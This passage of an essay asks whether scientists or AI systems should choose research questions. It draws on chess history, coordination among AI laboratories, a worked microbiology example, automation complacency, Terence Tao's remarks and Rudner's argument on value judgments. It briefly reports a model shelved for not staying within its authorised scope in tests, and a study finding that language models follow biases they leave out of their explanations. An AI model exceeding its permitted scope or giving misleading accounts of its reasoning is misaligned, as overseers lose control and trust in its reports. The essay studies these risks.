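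Chemists could have wasted years if they had tried to make every candidate. That risk is a good reason for a laboratory to keep an experienced person in charge of what it tests, and it would be an equally good reason to give the job to AI if AI became the better judge. For a hospital that runs two trials a year, one bad question could waste half of them, even if a person chose it.

### How long complementarity lasted in chess

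Chess gives some idea of how long people and machines can do better together than machines can alone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov helped to start "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer. Gwern describes what happened next:

1. Grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders.
2. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who often weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the computer. They still helped a great deal by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested.
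3. Around 2007, more and more games turned on human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, sometimes just a wrong click.
4. People then mostly prepared openings before the game and looked for new ones that would suit their program.

The second stage, which resembles a scientist picking from a list of AI-generated hypotheses, lasted for roughly a decade after the best program had beaten the best human. So people can remain useful after machines surpass them, but they can lose the ability to improve a machine's choices while they are still very good at the task by human standards.

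Chess is probably an unusually bad case for people, because its rules fix the aim and the measure of success, leaving nobody a problem to frame. A program could play millions of games and learn from each result, whereas an AI that chose research areas might wait years to find out whether it had chosen well. People and AI together could therefore keep doing better than AI alone at framing for much longer than they did at chess. The work people kept longest in chess, deciding which openings to prepare, is also the part most like choosing a research area, which may support this. But AI research has almost as much quick feedback as chess, so people may lose their advantage there much sooner than in biology.

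Chess players could also learn from the feedback when to stop changing the computer's moves, because a player whose changes kept losing games would soon notice. A laboratory director often has no such feedback, because nobody runs the projects she turned down. She might keep framing problems long after AI had become better at it, or hand the work over long before. Competition would correct only the mistakes that show up in results, and a laboratory can publish and win funding for years before anyone learns that its questions were poor.

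People still play chess against each other because they enjoy it and others like to watch. Some mathematicians may likewise keep choosing their own problems for what they learn from them, even if a machine chooses better. But a patient waiting for a drug has no similar reason to care who chose the research question.

### Could laboratories agree to keep the framing?

If competition pushes laboratories to hand framing to AI, they might prevent it by agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies that increasingly think they need to slow down but can't risk doing it alone. The same dilemma could arise over framing. Suppose two laboratories would each get a payoff of 3 if both kept framing their own problems and 2 if both handed framing to AI. If only one handed it over, that laboratory would get 4 and the other 1. Each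 laboratory then does better by handing framing over, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. An enforceable agreement to keep framing would give each of them 3.

Competition creates a dilemma for laboratories only if they think they would be worse off if all of them handed framing to AI. A laboratory that sees no danger in this would prefer to hand framing over even without competitors. OpenAI openly aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which suggests that it doesn't regard handing over some of the framing as a loss in itself.

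Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for help with coordination in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300. Willison lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories, and says intense competitive pressure is one of their concerns.

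The letter asks Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger Zvi supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reads it as preparation for slowing down later. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's aim of having "the option to buy time" to deal with risks, security and oversight.

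Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

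On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

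As their signatories and reporters describe them, these measures cover the pace of development, access for outsiders and companies' internal controls, but not who should choose research questions. A company could comply with all of them while an AI system chose every question its researchers worked on. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities comes closest to a commitment, but it describes current practice and isn't a promise to continue it.

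An agreement to limit how fast AI does research could still help indirectly, by limiting what companies could gain from removing the human framer. In the first illustration, handing framing to AI is worthwhile at s = 10 if AI-framed projects are worth 36% as much as human-framed ones, and at s = 100 if they are worth only 5% as much. Evaluators inside the companies could check who was choosing the questions, provided they were asked to and had access to researchers' conversations with AI.

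Events since the letter also suggest that a company can sometimes slow down by itself. In September, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But OpenAI was responding to a specific, visible failure. A laboratory that lets AI choose its questions may see only more results and faster progress, and so have no obvious reason to stop.

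A rule that humans must frame problems would be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, which inspectors can measure. Inspectors would have to find out whether a researcher thought of a question or got it from a model. A rule that covered all of science would also have to bind many thousands of laboratories. If it covered only frontier AI research, just a handful of companies would need to agree, but they would gain more from breaking the agreement than laboratories in any other field.

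## If humans approve the question, have they still framed it?

In many cases, an AI system would suggest the research question and a scientist would pick it. Laboratories have good reason to adopt this arrangement, because it saves most of the time that framing takes and a person still signs off on the decision. How far that approval counts as framing depends on what the system had already decided before the scientist looked.

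### Five questions out of 400

Suppose a microbiologist wants better treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. She asks an AI system for research questions about one hospital bacterium. Overnight it writes 400, ranks them and shows her its top five, each with a short plan and ten references. She picks the second, which asks whether an existing heart drug stops the bacterium from pumping an antibiotic out of its cells. Under the plan, the drug succeeds if it halves the antibiotic dose needed to stop the bacterium growing.

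| Framing decision | Who made it | What she would need to know to make it herself |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The scientist | Nothing more |
| Area | Shared: she named the bacterium, the system chose its pumps as the line of attack | The other lines of attack, and how far each has got |
| Specific question | Mostly the system | What the other 395 questions were, and why they ranked lower |
| Representation and measure of success | The system | How much the test varies between repeats, and how large a change would help a patient |
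| Split into parts | The system | Which experiments depend on which, and what each could rule out |
| When to revise | Nobody yet | What result would show that the question was a bad one |

We can roughly compare their shares of the third decision by counting how many times each halved the list. The system cut 400 questions to five, which is log₂(400/5) ≈ 6.3 halvings. She cut five to one, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3. The system therefore did nearly three quarters of the narrowing, and it also wrote the list. But she had excluded most of biology before it started. Fujimura's small change to the research area suggests that a short initial instruction may matter more than the final choice.

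Anna Pertl had even less choice, because Co-Scientist gave her only one strategy to accept or refuse. She had more influence when she corrected how it had interpreted her question.

The measure of success in the microbiologist's plan shows how approving can become framing. The standard laboratory test doubles the antibiotic dose at each step, and repeats of the same test often differ by one step, so a drug that seems to halve the dose needed may have done nothing. If she notices this and asks for a fourfold drop instead of a twofold one, she has framed the measure even though the system drafted it, but if she signs without noticing, the system has framed it. Her approval counts as framing if she could have recognised a bad choice and would have changed it.

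People have always worked on questions they didn't write. A doctoral student often gets a question from a supervisor, and a grant panel chooses among other people's proposals. In those cases, another person did the rest of the framing and can answer for it. But nobody compared the 395 discarded questions with the five that were kept.

People can also do a lot of framing without writing or choosing any question. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) describes SPARK, a system from Cologne that looks for informative patterns in images of tumour tissue. Its language model wrote the hypotheses and turned them into programs. But it could build the hypotheses only from a few cell types and tissue compartments, which came from a processing step that relied on pathologists' annotations. The pathologists had fixed how the tissue was represented, so they had much more control over the questions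 SPARK could generate than the microbiologist had over her list.

### Accepting what one can't check

A scientist who checks every AI suggestion at first may later stop. Lotz and Wenzel, who work at a German institute for digital medicine, point to "automation complacency", people's tendency to confirm an automatic system's decisions instead of questioning them. The review they cite, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found this in experts as well as beginners. But much of the research it covers concerns people such as pilots, who monitor equipment while doing other tasks. A scientist about to spend a year on a question has more time to think and more to lose, so she may be less complacent than the people in those studies.

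The microbiologist would still find the 50 references hard to check. Lotz and Wenzel report that when current models search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations name a real and relevant source that doesn't support the claim. At that rate, about 12 to 25 of her references wouldn't support what the plans say, and she could find them only by reading the papers.

Asking the system why it ranked one question above another may not help much. In an experiment that Lotz and Wenzel describe, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that language models can follow a bias without mentioning it in their explanations. The system might rank a question highly because the question resembles many published papers, then write a persuasive paragraph about its medical importance. Reading the complete record of an agent's steps is usually impractical too, because the record is too long.

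The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists who rely on AI may come to think they understand more than they do. They describe three illusions, and the shortlist could produce each of them:

- **Explanatory depth:** the microbiologist reads a fluent account of how the pumps work and believes she could explain them herself.
- **Exploratory breadth:** she sees that the system considered 400 questions and assumes it covered the subject, when it covered only the kinds of question it tends to produce.
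- **Objectivity:** she treats the ranking as neutral, although it reflects the literature the system learned from and the choices of the people who trained it.

Messeri and Crockett also worry about monocultures, by analogy with farming. If many laboratories use similar tools, they will favour questions that suit those tools, and scientists as a group will have more trouble noticing what they have missed.

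Their argument draws on research on how people overestimate their own knowledge when they can consult an expert source. They didn't test scientists choosing from AI shortlists, so the size of the effect in a laboratory is unknown. An AI list can also be broader than a person's own, as Co-Scientist's seems to have been for the two microbiologists at Imperial College London. Even a broad list can create the illusion of breadth, because a reader sees only what is on it.

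### Working on what AI makes cheap

Scientists may also choose different questions because AI has changed how much work each one takes. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) divide scientific work into generating ideas, deciding which to pursue, and accepting results as knowledge. They think AI may affect the second stage most, although people discuss it least. The paper, by an astronomer (Ting) and two philosophers, grew out of a December 2025 workshop at Ohio State University.

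The point about cost comes from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. He observed that hypotheses come in great numbers, and that testing even one takes so much time, energy and money that economy would override every other consideration. An invented example shows how strongly this could affect a scientist's choices. Suppose she judges question A to be worth 10 units and expects it to take 100 days, while question B is worth 2 units and takes 40 days. A gives 0.1 units a day and B gives 0.05, so she chooses A. If AI then cuts the work on B to 4 days and leaves A unchanged, B gives 0.5 units a day and she switches to B.

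The switch can make sense. If she could find 25 more questions like B, she would produce 50 units in the time that A takes. It is a mistake if good, quick questions run out, if each adds less than the last, or if B looked valuable only because journals and employers count papers. Ting and colleagues worry most about habit. Scientists seldom write down what makes an idea worth pursuing, so their standards could move towards what AI makes easy without anyone deciding that they should.

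Astronomy is a clear example of this. According to Ting and colleagues, the field advances mainly when astronomers can make new kinds of observations, such as those from the James Webb Space Telescope or the gravitational-wave detector LIGO. AI is very good at finding missed patterns in old archives and has already produced insights that way, but it helps less with designing the next instrument. If archive projects took almost no effort, astronomers might spend less time on new observations and could become worse at designing and judging them.

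Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for such a shift in 41.3 million research papers. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. Hao and colleagues used a language model to pick out the papers that had used AI, and compared its choices with experts' labels by computing

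F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the papers it picked that really used AI, and R is the share of all AI papers that it found. It scored 0.875, and a perfect classifier would score 1. To measure the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how much of the space AI papers and other papers covered.

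Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. The first two figures imply about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. An ambitious scientist therefore has a strong reason to use AI even if science as a whole becomes a little narrower.

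The study doesn't establish that AI caused the narrowing. The project's own page, the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, describes AI adoption as "associated with" a contraction. Fields with large datasets may attract both AI users and crowds of researchers, in which case the crowding would have happened anyway. Productive scientists may also be quicker to try new tools, which would explain part of the career difference between AI users and other scientists.

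Zhao (2026) notes in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that the study counts any type of AI, including early machine learning. Most of the study period came before chatbots, so most of the tools probably analysed data for questions people had already asked. The results therefore provide reasonable evidence that scientists move towards what their tools do well, but very little evidence about what happens when the tools propose the questions.

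A 2026 analysis of US federal research funding, cited by Lotz and Wenzel, comes closer to that. It found that proposals made with AI were more similar to ideas that had already won funding. This too is an association, and AI may not be the cause, since cautious applicants may use it most.

### Losing the feel for a problem

Ting and colleagues warn that if scientists leave solving problems to AI and keep finding them for themselves, they may lose the expertise that finding problems requires. They also describe an alternative in which AI does only the most routine tasks and people still do much of the solving.

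Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has made the best-known version of this warning. Lotz and Wenzel credit him with the phrase "flattening of the difficulty profile", which they trace to a Mastodon post from September 2026. Mathematicians normally know which problems are routine, which are hard and which are just out of reach, partly because they know who has tried them and failed. If anyone can get an answer to nearly any problem with a prompt, mathematicians lose that sense of relative difficulty. People still have to pick out the few questions that would lead to much further progress, and doing so becomes harder.

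Tao applies the same image to individual problems in the passage of the post that Willison (2026) quotes. He writes that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". He says even a rumour that someone is working on one can now set off a huge AI effort "to flatten it" before the original project has reached its potential. In another passage, which readers quoted on Hacker News, he calls identifying a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource".

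Solving problems teaches mathematicians things they need to frame new ones. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao points out that two people who set out to prove a conjecture also have unstated goals. They want to learn how the proof connects to earlier work, which technique overcomes which difficulty and what to ask next, and to get better at solving problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* adds that human proofs leave a record of instructive dead ends, which AI proofs mostly lack. The microbiologist would need this sort of knowledge to judge her shortlist, since someone who has watched three drugs fail in the same way can tell when a fourth is likely to.

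A human has dominated a field before. In *Millennium Pastimes*, Alberto recalls that William Thurston became so good at foliations, a topic in geometry, that people advised graduate students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston eventually moved on to other topics, but an AI company's model would not have to.

Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học* reports that Tao, in a talk at Harvard, urged mathematicians to leave the heavy technical solving to AI and concentrate on posing new questions, explaining what theorems mean and directing the tools. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he said at Caltech on 9 October that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now "actively harmful" to mathematics. His proposal is close to the division-of-labour view, and it faces the difficulty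 he himself describes. If mathematicians learn to pose good questions by solving problems, they need another way to learn once AI does the solving.

Studying AI's proofs might be that other way. Tao has suggested libraries of rough machine proofs for people to refine, and several commenters on Hacker News expect mathematicians to learn from AI's proofs as chess players learn from engines. Another commenter replied that this resembles only the first stage of a mathematician's training. A student begins by working through results that others have proved, so she knows that each has a solution. For a doctorate, she has to tackle a problem without knowing whether it has a solution, how long it might take or which techniques will help. A person who chooses research questions has to estimate these same things.

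Ting and colleagues give a more hopeful precedent. About twenty years ago, some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on computer simulations, because they thought real understanding required solving the equations by hand. Astronomers now accept simulations as legitimate and use them to learn how their theories behave in complicated cases. So scientists can give up one kind of solving without losing their judgment. But an astronomer can change a simulation's settings and watch what happens, and she would learn much less from an agent that returned a finished paper.

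The evidence here is mostly testimony from people who know their fields well. None of them measured whether scientists who stop solving problems start choosing worse ones.

### Which decisions depend on values?

AI might one day frame problems better than people do. Even then, some framing decisions may belong to people because skill doesn't settle them. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao argued that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

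The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he wrote, but evidence never proves an empirical hypothesis completely. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand far more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. She can't do her job without weighing how bad mistakes would be, so she makes value judgments as a scientist.

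Decision theory allows a more exact statement. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, A the harm of accepting it if it is false, and R the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected harm of (1 − p)A and rejecting it has an expected harm of pR, so she should accept when

p > A / (A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for buckles, any probability above 50% is enough. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times worse than wrongly declaring it dangerous, she needs a probability above 99.9%. An AI system could calculate p better than any person, but it can't get the ratio of A to R from the same data, because that ratio expresses how much people mind each kind of harm.

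The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They could report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would work in a similar way. Rudner had anticipated the objection. To report a probability of 97%, he argued, a scientist must first accept that 97% is the right figure, and so must decide that she has checked enough. Somebody must likewise decide how much checking an AI system should do before it reports.

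Rudner's argument applies to the first and fourth framing decisions, because the aim expresses what people want and the measure of success includes how much error they will tolerate. When the microbiologist's system set its threshold at half the dose, it also set how much risk of a false hope was acceptable, and she may not have noticed the decision. Splitting a problem into parts depends mostly on skill, so Rudner's argument gives no reason to reserve it for people. Revising sometimes takes only skill, as when replacing a faulty test, but lowering the standard of proof is a judgment about how much error to tolerate.

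An AI system might learn people's values and apply them, and might even predict what a patients' group would say more accurately than the group's chairman. But a doctor who can predict her patient's decision still asks for consent, because the patient has the right to make that decision. Alberto makes a similar point about a world in which AI proves, explains and ranks theorems. Unless people automate everything, somebody eventually has to decide what to build, teach or fund.

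People choose aims partly by what they believe is possible, and they may rely on AI to judge that. Suppose a medical charity can fund either a search for a cure, worth 100 units to its members, or a drug that slows the disease, worth 20. An AI adviser puts the chance of success at 10% for the cure and 80% for the drug. The expected values are 10 and 16, so the charity funds the drug. If the true chance of a cure is 20%, its expected value is 20, and the wrong estimate has led the charity to choose the wrong aim even though nobody interfered with its values.

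Human advisers have the same influence, and a charity can protect itself by asking several of them. That works less well if the advisers all consult the same model. The reply shows that a rule reserving aims for people would protect very little by itself, but not that people should hand their aims over. People also need some independent idea of what can be done, and in research they have mostly got that by trying to do it.

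### What real human framing would require

The microbiologist could make the question more her own by writing some notes before she looks at the list. She could note two or three questions of her own, what would make any question worth a year's work, and how strong a result she would need. She could then compare the ranking with her notes.

She could also read a random sample of the 395 rejected questions. If she would prefer one in ten of them to the system's top five, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of those. If she would prefer only one in a hundred, the chance drops to about 18%. A small sample can therefore reveal a ranking that is very different from her own, but it will usually miss a single good question that the system ranked too low.

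Other people would need a record of who originated the question, which is the purpose of Tian and Narayanan's scale from F-0 to F-2. Such a record can be short. In a box in their article, Lotz and Wenzel explain that its structure and argument came from discussions among colleagues, that AI agents searched and summarised the literature, and that they themselves read every work they cite. They also admit that the agents sometimes gave one-sided assessments or got authors' names wrong. A research paper could have a similar box with a line for each of the six framing decisions.

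Laboratories would also have to keep people in practice. Lotz and Wenzel argue that someone who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one properly, so training has to preserve skills that people no longer seem to need in their daily work. A laboratory could reserve some problems for people to solve without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

All this takes time. At three minutes each, reading the 20 sampled questions would take an hour, and reading all 395 would take about 20 hours. Checking the 50 references at 20 minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. Two or three days is a small part of a year-long project, but a laboratory with faster rivals would feel pressure to skip the checks on shorter projects. Keeping people in practice takes longer, because they would spend months on problems that AI could solve overnight.

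The record is also easy to falsify, since a scientist can present a machine's question as her own. Even honest scientists might have a reason to keep poor records. Tao warns that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions if a rumour is enough to attract a swarm of AI competitors, and a full log of someone's conversations with a model would be far more useful to a rival than a rumour. The log may also not be safe with the company that runs the model. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express of allegations of plagiarism involving chats considered private. Journals could reduce the problem by asking for a dated record that stays sealed until publication.

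The microbiologist would find it harder to fake judgment in a conversation than on a form. A colleague could take one of the rejected questions and ask her why the one she approved is better, why she set the threshold where she did, and what result would make her stop. If she had only signed the form, she would struggle to answer. She could ask the AI to prepare her, but if she learned enough to defend the choice well, she would also know enough to change it.
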